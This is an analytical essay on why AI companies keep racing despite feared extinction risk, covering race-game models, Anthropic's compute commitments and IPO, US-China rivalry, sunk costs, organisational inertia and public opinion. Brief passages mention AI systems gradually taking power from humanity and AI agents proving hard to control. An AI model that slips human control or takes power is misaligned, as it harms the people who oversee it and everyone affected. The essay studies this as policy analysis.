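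A hostile takeover cannot explain Anthropic's conduct, because its seven co-founders control the votes.

### When the owners would die too

Poisoned water in West Virginia did little harm to DuPont shareholders in other states. Human extinction, which some AI leaders fear, would kill the shareholders and the leaders too. It would also end lawsuits, so an AI company can expect to pay nothing in damages for causing it. The main remaining deterrent is that the people in charge do not want to die or see everyone else die.

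That deterrent may be too weak, according to Katja Grace's article *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022). She imagines someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest model so far and believes there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. Cancelling the project would badly damage his career. If he values humanity's future ten times as much as his career, a 1% risk to that future is only as bad to him as losing a tenth of his career, so he goes ahead. If cancelling would end his career, he would stop only if he valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as his career.

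Customers can reason the same way. Another of Grace's characters can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power from humanity, and this bothers her, but her one purchase makes almost no difference.

The private cost of a risk to everyone's life is far smaller than the social cost. Shapira and Zingales started from a value of $6.2 million per life, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At that rate, a 1% risk of death costs one person $62,000, while the same risk to eight billion people costs about $500 trillion. The $62,000 is surely too low for a billionaire founder, who probably also has a family to think about. But even if she wanted $100 million to accept the risk, she would still gain from a project that added $1 billion to the value of her shares.

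Delay further reduces the harm that decision-makers can expect to suffer themselves. Grace expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that led to it, when some of the people who made them would have died anyway.

The argument gets weaker as the odds of catastrophe rise. Amodei estimated the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%, and few people would risk their lives at those odds for a larger fortune. But his estimate was for AI as a whole, and any one project adds only part of the risk. Someone who expects a competitor to build the same system anyway may think their own project adds almost none.

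## Why do companies that fear the technology still race to build it?

In a race dynamic, each company takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do the same. The companies can end up building a technology faster than any of them would like. A game with two companies shows how this can happen.

Each company can develop AI fast or carefully. The winner gets the profits of leading the market, which are worth 100. If both companies choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one goes fast, its chance is 90%. Each company that goes fast also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, which would cost both companies 200 each, whatever speed they chose.

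If both companies are careful, each can expect half the prize, or 50. A company that races alone has a 90% chance of the prize and a 10% risk of losing 200, so it can expect 90 − 20 = 70. Its careful rival has a 10% chance of the prize and the same risk of loss, so it can expect 10 − 20 = −10. If both race, the risk is 20%, and each can expect 50 − 40 = 10.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
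|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | −10 |
| It is fast | 70 | 10 |

Suppose two companies are developing a risky technology, and each is 20 points better off going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 10 points each, though they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even when both companies understand the danger. A promise to be careful would not help, because each company would gain by breaking it. A rule that bound both to be careful would leave each 40 points better off.

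### How much fear would stop the race?

Going fast raises a company's chance of winning by 40 points, which is worth 40. It also adds 10 points of risk, which costs a tenth of whatever the company thinks a catastrophe would cost it. Racing therefore stops paying once a company values the catastrophe at more than 400, or four times the prize. In general, a company races if:

extra chance of winning × prize > added risk × cost of a catastrophe

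If a catastrophe costs less than 400, companies may race even when racing is a bad deal for all of them. At a cost of 300, for example, two racing companies can each expect to lose 10, so both would be better off if nobody could build the technology. But a company that turned careful while its rival raced could expect to lose 20.

Money alone is unlikely to take a company past 400, because its owners can lose no more than they invested. To go higher, its leaders would have to care about the people who would die. Most people would surely rate human extinction as more than four times as bad as losing a market, and some people applied a strict limit in a deadlier contest than this one. In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go on if the chance was above about three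 in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn (2025) recounts this in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* and calls that degree of precision "pure fantasy".

AI leaders who share Compton's horror may still race if they believe their own company adds little risk. If each fast company added 1 point of risk instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 400 to 4,000.

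They may also believe that one racing company is nearly as dangerous as two. Suppose the first company to race adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, the second adds only 2, and a catastrophe costs 500. Against a careful rival, a company can expect 50 if it is careful and 40 if it races. Against a racing rival, it can expect −40 if it is careful and −10 if it races. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does, so whether both are careful depends on whether each trusts the other to be.

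*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with an exchange that sounds like this second game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such answers are easy to give when nobody expects the pause to happen, so they are weak evidence of what either man would do.

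In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can each stop racing for good at any time. If the danger is high enough, each wants to stop as long as the other does. Both stop when each can see immediately that the other has stopped and knows that the other is rational. If they trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

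In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, modeled companies that can slow down and speed up again. They found that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, that pacing can be stable when it is high, and that either can happen in between. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide a new model for months can build a large lead before its rival knows to respond.

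According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, a bigger catastrophe does not deter racing. Its argument is that the loss falls on everyone, no matter who causes it, and so cancels out when a company compares racing with waiting. This would be true in the two-company game if the rival were certain to race and the second racer added no risk. If a company adds any risk by racing, a bad enough potential catastrophe would always deter it.

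### The Chicago model

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University modeled how a race between companies changes as the number of companies grows. The companies compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

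They found that splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of companies, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

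A third company has this effect in the simple game. Suppose a fast company is still nine times as likely to win as a careful one. If all three race, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and faces a 30% risk of catastrophe, for an expected payoff of about −27. If one company turned careful while the other two raced, its expected payoff would be about −35, so all three keep racing.

In Dziuda's model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. If there are few, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of doom, so limiting computing power could raise that risk. If there are many, extra resources increase the risk. Dziuda favours reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first might also help by encouraging private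 companies to be more careful. A way for one company to commit credibly to going slower might help too, because in the model its rivals would respond by slowing down.

The model may also explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI and asking for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may want industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the two-company game, a binding rule is worth 40 to each company, even if the company cares only about its own interests.

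That explanation fits the facts, but so do less flattering ones. A company might ask for rules it expects never to face, or rules that would burden smaller rivals more. Its position on a particular limit when lawmakers could pass it is better evidence of its motives than a general appeal for regulation.

### An older model, and a disagreement about numbers

The Chicago model adds market structure to an earlier model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the earlier model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution. The team with the highest skill minus precaution builds AI first, and its level of precaution is the probability that the AI does not cause a disaster.

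The teams also have some degree of "enmity", which ranges from zero, where they don't mind who wins, to one, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anybody is, including itself, then:

risk of disaster = 1 − range of skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The risk is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose skill varies over the same range as precautions, so the range is 1. Two teams with full enmity then face a 50% risk of disaster, and five such teams face 80%. If the two teams cared half as much about beating each other, they would take every precaution and the risk would fall to zero.

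Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with full enmity know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Openness usually benefits the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there a company learns that its rival has stopped, and can stop in return. Publishing test scores that show a close race could therefore do harm, while letting rivals verify that a training run has stopped could help.

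Economists disagree about whether more competitors always means more danger. In a solo paper a year before the Chicago paper, Polborn found that the risk is highest with two competitors. In that model, only the least cautious company's choice affects the risk, and the only drawback of caution is a weaker product. With many rivals, a small cut in caution is less likely to decide who wins, so companies gain less from it. In both models, a lone developer is safer than two rivals, but neither model accounts for the dangers a monopoly on AGI would create.

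*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of rivalry. Its model runs from AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Gan's scenario | Months from start to end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | about 28 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | about 15 | 81% |
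| Three companies under a common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Three companies under a common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |

The common rule is the one that would maximize the companies' joint profits, and at first it is almost a pause. The figures are useful for comparing rows, not as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to them. Even the comparisons depend on the model's assumptions. For example, if being early mattered half as much for winning, the chance of catastrophe with three racing companies would fall from 75% to 49%.

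### "Someone else will do it anyway"

People on both sides of the Pacific say they carry on because others would build the technology anyway. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and expects AI to match him at it within a year. In a blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies' models would still develop and end his career even if he slacked off.

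He is probably right about himself, since one engineer's absence would hardly change when AI overtakes engineers. The argument is weaker for a whole company, and its strength depends on how many others are racing. In Gan's main calculation, going from five racing companies to four changes nothing, but going from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, which is few enough for a single company to matter.

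Even if someone else would build the technology anyway, they would often build it later. In Gan's model, two companies take about ten months longer than three. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

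The argument also leaves out the effect that joining the race can have on rivals' plans. In Gan's model, an entrepreneur might see two companies racing and found a third on the grounds that they will build the technology anyway. They would, but her company gives each of them another competitor to beat. As a result, the share of computing power that each company devotes to making AI more capable rises from 11% to 50%, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 22 percentage points.

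Liu's post suggests that something similar happens in practice, though one researcher's blog post cannot show how common it is. He wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Anthropic's success is thus one of his reasons for working on a competitor, while American companies point to developers like DeepSeek as a reason to keep going.

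A company already in the race has a better case for staying than an outsider has for joining. If one of Gan's three companies slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the company gives up much of its chance of winning for a small part of the safety that a common rule would bring. In the Chicago model, one company acting alone can achieve more, provided that its rivals believe its commitment. Either way, the argument that someone else would build the technology anyway is no reason to oppose a rule that binds every company, because the rule would stop the others too.

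### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders think they can make the whole industry safer by competing in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so gets AI companies to compete on safety. In a follow-up essay, he denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

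*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's main example, which is about hiring. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

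Safety practices have spread, whatever the cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work long-term. The report also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Competition for staff and goodwill should therefore spread cheap practices more easily than expensive ones, and slowing down is among the most expensive.

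Even an expensive safety practice may achieve less than it seems to if companies keep racing. Gan calculated that if every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by racing faster.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic encourages rivals not only to copy its safety work but also to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If Anthropic's own standards are too low, as he believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. He adds that Amodei accepts that a company can lead on safety from second place. If so, the strategy requires Anthropic to be successful enough for others to take notice, but not to build the most capable model.

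Some insiders are harsher. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his announcement, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it does so only some of the time. The strategy has not slowed the race. Amodei conceded as much when he led the September call for a slowdown, writing that investment in preventing risks was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly.

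### Competition with China

That month, reporters asked President Trump whether he would support slowing AI development. He cited China and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) points out that Amodei qualified his own call in a similar way, saying that the United States could slow down only as much as possible without letting China catch up. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that even that went too far.

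The argument is a serious one because companies in one country can ask their government to bind them all, but no government can bind both the United States and China. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the rivalry as a game like the one at the start of this section, where both countries have reason to speed up until they find a way to coordinate. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be unstable, because either side could easily break out of it and a country that fell months behind might never catch up.

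The case for racing depends heavily on the size of the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the winner could dominate the loser completely. According to another RAND report, AGI may spread as earlier technologies did, with rivals copying the leader until its advantage disappears, or it may let the leader stay ahead permanently. In the two-company game, halving the prize to 50 would halve the threshold to 200, and the companies would no longer gain by racing.

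Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given that factories, energy and alliances matter too. And if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn that thought into a general objection to racing. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a country about to lose the race might go to war to avoid losing, and a country in a hurry might lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the version of the game where each side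 wants to match the other. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar case, comparing the choice to race with a nuclear first strike, which may tempt only a side that expects to be hit.

That is a good reply to anyone who wants to race because they think superintelligence would be all-powerful. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary military advantage with a small risk of catastrophe, because under those assumptions the prisoner's dilemma remains.

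Amodei's own answer is to slow China down as well. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support for this, because when teams know each other's skill, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. A larger American lead could therefore allow more time for safety. However, the leader has to use that time for caution, and three American companies racing one another may use it to move faster instead.

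The chip restrictions also reduce trust, as Beijing's hostile reaction suggests. If the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, this matters little, because trust would not have stopped either of them from racing. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, the restrictions could damage the trust that both sides need to slow down.

Even in Amodei's version of the argument, competition with China limits how far American companies can slow down together, but it does not explain why they have to race each other in the meantime.

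## What keeps a company going once money, staff and habits are committed?

A company with no rivals can still find it hard to slow down. It may owe years of rent on buildings it has promised to use. Its staff may be used to working in one way, and other businesses may depend on it. Inertia can therefore be financial, organisational or technological. Financial inertia is the easiest to observe because companies have to publish many of their debts and contracts.

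### Sunk costs and promised costs

A sunk cost is money that a company has already spent and cannot get back, so it should not affect the next decision. Suppose a company has spent $8 billion on a data centre that will cost another $3 billion to finish. If the finished building would earn $5 billion, the company should finish it, even though the whole project will lose $6 billion. If it would earn only $2 billion, the company should abandon the project. Continuing so as not to waste the first $8 billion would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

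Money that a company has promised but not yet paid can keep a project going even if no one commits the sunk cost fallacy. Suppose an AI project would bring in $10 billion and need $6 billion of computing power and $2 billion of other spending, leaving a profit of $2 billion. The chief executive counts the danger to other people as a cost of $3 billion, so she turns the project down.

Now suppose she had signed a contract for the computing power a year earlier, before she knew of the danger, and can neither cancel it nor use the computers for anything else. She owes the $6 billion either way. Stopping would save only $2 billion and give up $10 billion, so she goes ahead. Her reasoning is sound and she cares about the danger as much as before, but she would now stop only if avoiding it were worth $8 billion to her, instead of $2 billion.

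Debt adds to the pressure. A company that built its data centre out of savings can leave it half empty for a year and earn less, but one that borrowed has to keep up the payments or lose control to its creditors. If it gets into trouble, it may also have a reason to gamble. If it owes $60 billion and a cautious plan would leave it with $50 billion, its owners would get nothing. A risky plan with an even chance of $100 billion or nothing would be worth $20 billion to them on average, because limited liability leaves the creditors with the loss if it fails.

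### What the AI companies owe

Anthropic has sunk little money into buildings and machines, but it has promised to spend a great deal. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). By November its purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

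About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Payments then average roughly $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. Its savings could cover a shortfall for a while, but they would eventually run out if revenue didn't grow. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with the company's income, about 80% of which comes from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can leave with little or no notice.

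Anthropic is less firmly tied than the $900.9 billion suggests, because some of its contracts are easier to leave than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Anthropic has also taken a twenty-year lease on a data centre campus in Kentucky. But either side can end its agreement with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, at ninety days' notice (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

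Some of Anthropic's funding rewards growth directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of that funding depend on revenue targets. The $42 billion of notes cover rent on chips, and their interest compounds. A debt at 9% doubles in about eight years, so a company that puts off earning ends up owing much more.

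At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low growth forecast, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. The resulting margin protects the company if demand is weak, but it could also pay for a deliberate slowdown.

The contracts also commit Anthropic to paying for computing power, but they don't require it to use that power for more capable models. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. It could move some of the research computing to safety work, or serve more customers with its existing models. But having to pay the bills pushes the company towards work that sells. Safety work brings in little money directly, and customers who can leave at any time may go to a rival with a better model.

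The large technology companies owe even more. In *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to thirty years. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. The total includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content deals. Even so, spending is so high that Alphabet and Meta now pay out more cash than their businesses bring in.

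Borrowing fills part of the gap. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, which pays Google for computing power. If Anthropic slowed down, Google, one of its largest shareholders, could lose money on both its investment and its sales.

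### Would a market fall slow them down?

Investors grew nervous in the autumn of 2026, and in the week of Anthropic's flotation the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, and they ended the first day at $97.17. The 17% gain came on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, said that such a gain is about average for an American flotation and reflects the banks' skill more than demand for AI (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

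Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise new money, but existing contracts still stand. A fall in the market should reduce companies' new commitments well before it reduces what they have already contracted to build. If the fall lasts, it may also push companies to sell harder, since they still have to pay for that capacity.

A stock market listing could add more pressure, which OpenAI has avoided for now by postponing its listing. At Anthropic this pressure is unlikely to come through shareholder votes, since the founders control most of them. It is more likely to come through the staff, who own a lot of shares.

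### Staff with shares

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, calculates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares at the offer price, an average of $44 million each. Early hires pull the average up. According to one set of estimates cited by Cameron, no more than 2,800 employees have over $10 million, and about 600 have over $100 million. Staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. If a voluntary slowdown cut the share price by a quarter before anyone sold, the average employee would lose $11 million on paper.

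The seven co-founders hold about $19.9 billion each and have pledged to give away 80% of it. The pledge weakens the selfish motive, but a founder who wants to fund good causes can still give more if the shares are worth more.

Wealth can also free employees to leave, since someone with $10 million can afford to resign on principle. Palazzolo asked whether many would in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, a newsletter published on the day of the IPO. Even many departures might not slow the company, because if the people who worry most leave first, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with the work on average.

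A financial stake can affect what people believe as well as what they do. In an experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995), pairs of students read the same case file and bargained over a mock lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. When students learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side had apparently biased how they read the evidence. An engineer who gets shares before studying the dangers of AI may read with the same bias, though someone whose own life may be at risk has much more reason to get the facts right than a student in a mock lawsuit.

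The psychologist Albert Bandura studied what he called moral disengagement, the ways people do harm without thinking badly of themselves. They may point to a worthy purpose, use softer words for what they do, play down the damage, blame the victims, or leave the responsibility to somebody else. In *Moral Disengagement in the Corporate World*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) examined documents and public statements from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica industries, and found that each industry had used all but one of the methods on their list.

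Some AI developers make similar statements, saying that AI will cure diseases or that someone else would build it anyway. Such reasons are convenient, but they can also be true. AI may well cure diseases, so saying so does not by itself show that the speaker is making excuses. A better sign would be if the speaker gave a new reason for continuing whenever somebody refuted the last one.

### Habits of mind and routine

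People may also persist because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Staw tested this on 240 business students in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974, published as an article in 1976). Each student played a manager in a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should get $10 million for research, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. Some students then saw that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, while others saw that it had done badly. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

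Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million. In the other three groups, the chosen division got between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Students who saw the same poor figures but had not made the first choice gave less, so a struggling division's need for money can't explain the result. Researchers call this behaviour escalation of commitment.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one that failed in 2021 and one with a mixed outcome in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of the wider research by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), found that people tend to persist more when they made the original decision themselves.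 The effect is probably real but smaller and less reliable than it appeared in Staw's experiment. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan pointed out that much of the early evidence came from students in controlled settings, then tested some remedies in a working organisation.

Founders still run Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the people with the most to justify are in charge. But the students in Staw's experiment increased their commitment after bad news, and these companies have mostly had commercial success. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what the founders might do if their strategy began to fail than to what they are doing now.

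A company can also resist change when no individual has anything to justify. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1984) argued that customers and investors prefer reliable organisations, and that the routines that make an organisation reliable also make it slow to change. On this theory, inertia is a side effect of success and should grow with age and size. An organisation that changes something as basic as its mission or technology should also run a higher risk of collapse.

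Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993), in *Resetting the Clock*, tested the theory on about a thousand Finnish newspapers over almost two centuries. As the theory predicted, newspapers that made major changes were more likely to close. But a newspaper that had made one kind of change was also more likely to make the same kind again. Change can become a routine too, so a company that releases a stronger model every few months may get into the habit of doing so.

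### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Routines can also weaken a safety standard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Under the design, hot gas was never supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and accepted the risk. They found more damage after later flights and gradually accepted more of it, as each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgment. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger took off on an unusually cold morning, a joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

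Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it would once have taken as a warning. In her account, managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and pressure to launch had become so ordinary that they hardly noticed it. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

Her account may be too kind to the managers. Six months before the disaster, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, he and his colleagues advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. The managers were still aware of the danger, because their engineers had just described it to them.

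Hindsight is also a problem. Engineers in every field relax their limits as they learn more, and they are often right to, but these decisions rarely get written about unless they end in an accident. To tell normalisation of deviance from ordinary learning, an investigator has to check whether the engineers had good new evidence of safety or only a run of flights without an accident so far.

### When others come to depend on it

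Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, used "technological momentum" to describe how a large system gathers people, equipment and interests that keep it going. He argued that society can shape a system fairly easily while it is young, but that the system increasingly shapes society as it matures. He did not think this momentum was irresistible.

*Technological Momentum in History* (1969) describes a case from the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and during the war it built large plants to do so. Afterwards it needed a new use for its engineers and equipment, so it turned to making methanol, and then to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the petrol could not compete, but IG Farben, the group to which BASF now belonged, had invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 it signed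 a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed a price that covered its costs and a profit.

IG Farben continued with a product that was losing money, as we would expect if inertia drove the company, but not if it simply sought profit. However, besides protecting its past investment, it may also have been betting that oil would become scarce again.

*Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (Unruh, 2000) applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels. As more people bought petrol cars, it became profitable to open more petrol stations and train more mechanics, which made petrol cars even more convenient. Governments built roads and came to rely on fuel taxes. A cleaner car then had to compete with this whole system, even if it was the better machine. Such lock-in can delay a change by decades without preventing it, as the spread of electric cars shows.

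The AI industry already has some of these commitments. Data centre companies can borrow to build because Anthropic has promised to pay rent, so a slowdown would also hurt those companies and their lenders. Customers are less tied to any one developer, since many can cancel at short notice, but a business that leaves Anthropic for OpenAI still depends on AI. The industry may therefore become locked in even if customers can easily replace any one company in it.

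### What can anyone actually observe?

Records show AI companies' contracts, debts and shareholdings, but not how these influence decisions. There is even less evidence of escalating commitment or eroding standards inside these companies. The Bank of England notes that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control. A company that sees many such incidents and few disasters could come to accept them as normal, as NASA did with faults on the space shuttle, or it could be learning which ones matter. Comparing its past and present safety limits, and checking what evidence justified each change, would help distinguish the two.

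The leading AI companies are young, which is evidence against strong organisational inertia. Anthropic is five years old, and OpenAI has grown from a non-profit laboratory into a business worth over a trillion dollars in eleven years. Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts that organisations this young should be fairly easy to change. Yet OpenAI's restructurings have made it easier to raise money for larger models, and none has slowed it down. Habit could explain this, but the prospect of profit explains it just as well.

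New investors with no past decision to defend bought Anthropic's shares in November, so AI development evidently still looks profitable to outsiders. Inertia would become visible only if it stopped looking profitable to them for a year or more. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX in ninety days, so the contract could not then explain why it kept paying $1.25 billion a month for computing power it could not use profitably.

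## How does public opposition fail to become law?

Contracts and habits can make it hard for a company to stop on its own, but a law could force it to. Most Americans want AI developed more slowly and under stricter control, and they elect the people who write the laws. Yet a majority can hold a view for years without it becoming law. Politicians may pay little attention to it or fear losing investment, and the industry may persuade them to wait.

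### Do majorities get what they want?

The best-known study of this question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about possible policy changes, such as cutting Medicare or giving the president a line-item veto. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (people at the 90th percentile of income). They also recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years.

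Gilens and Page found that policy changes favoured by one in five affluent people were adopted about 18% of the time, while those favoured by four in five were adopted about 45% of the time. Support among middle-income people made almost no difference once they had allowed for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Replying to a critic in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) accepted that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but thought this happened largely because richer people wanted the same things.

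The two groups do usually agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, went through the same proposals and found that majorities of the middle and the affluent took the same side on 89.6% of them. That left 185 disagreements:

| | Proposals | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent in favour, middle against | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 78 | 20 | 58 |

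Affluent people got their way in 98 of these cases, or 53%, and middle-income people in 87. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. But 37% of the policy changes that only affluent people wanted were adopted, compared with 26% of those that only middle-income people wanted.

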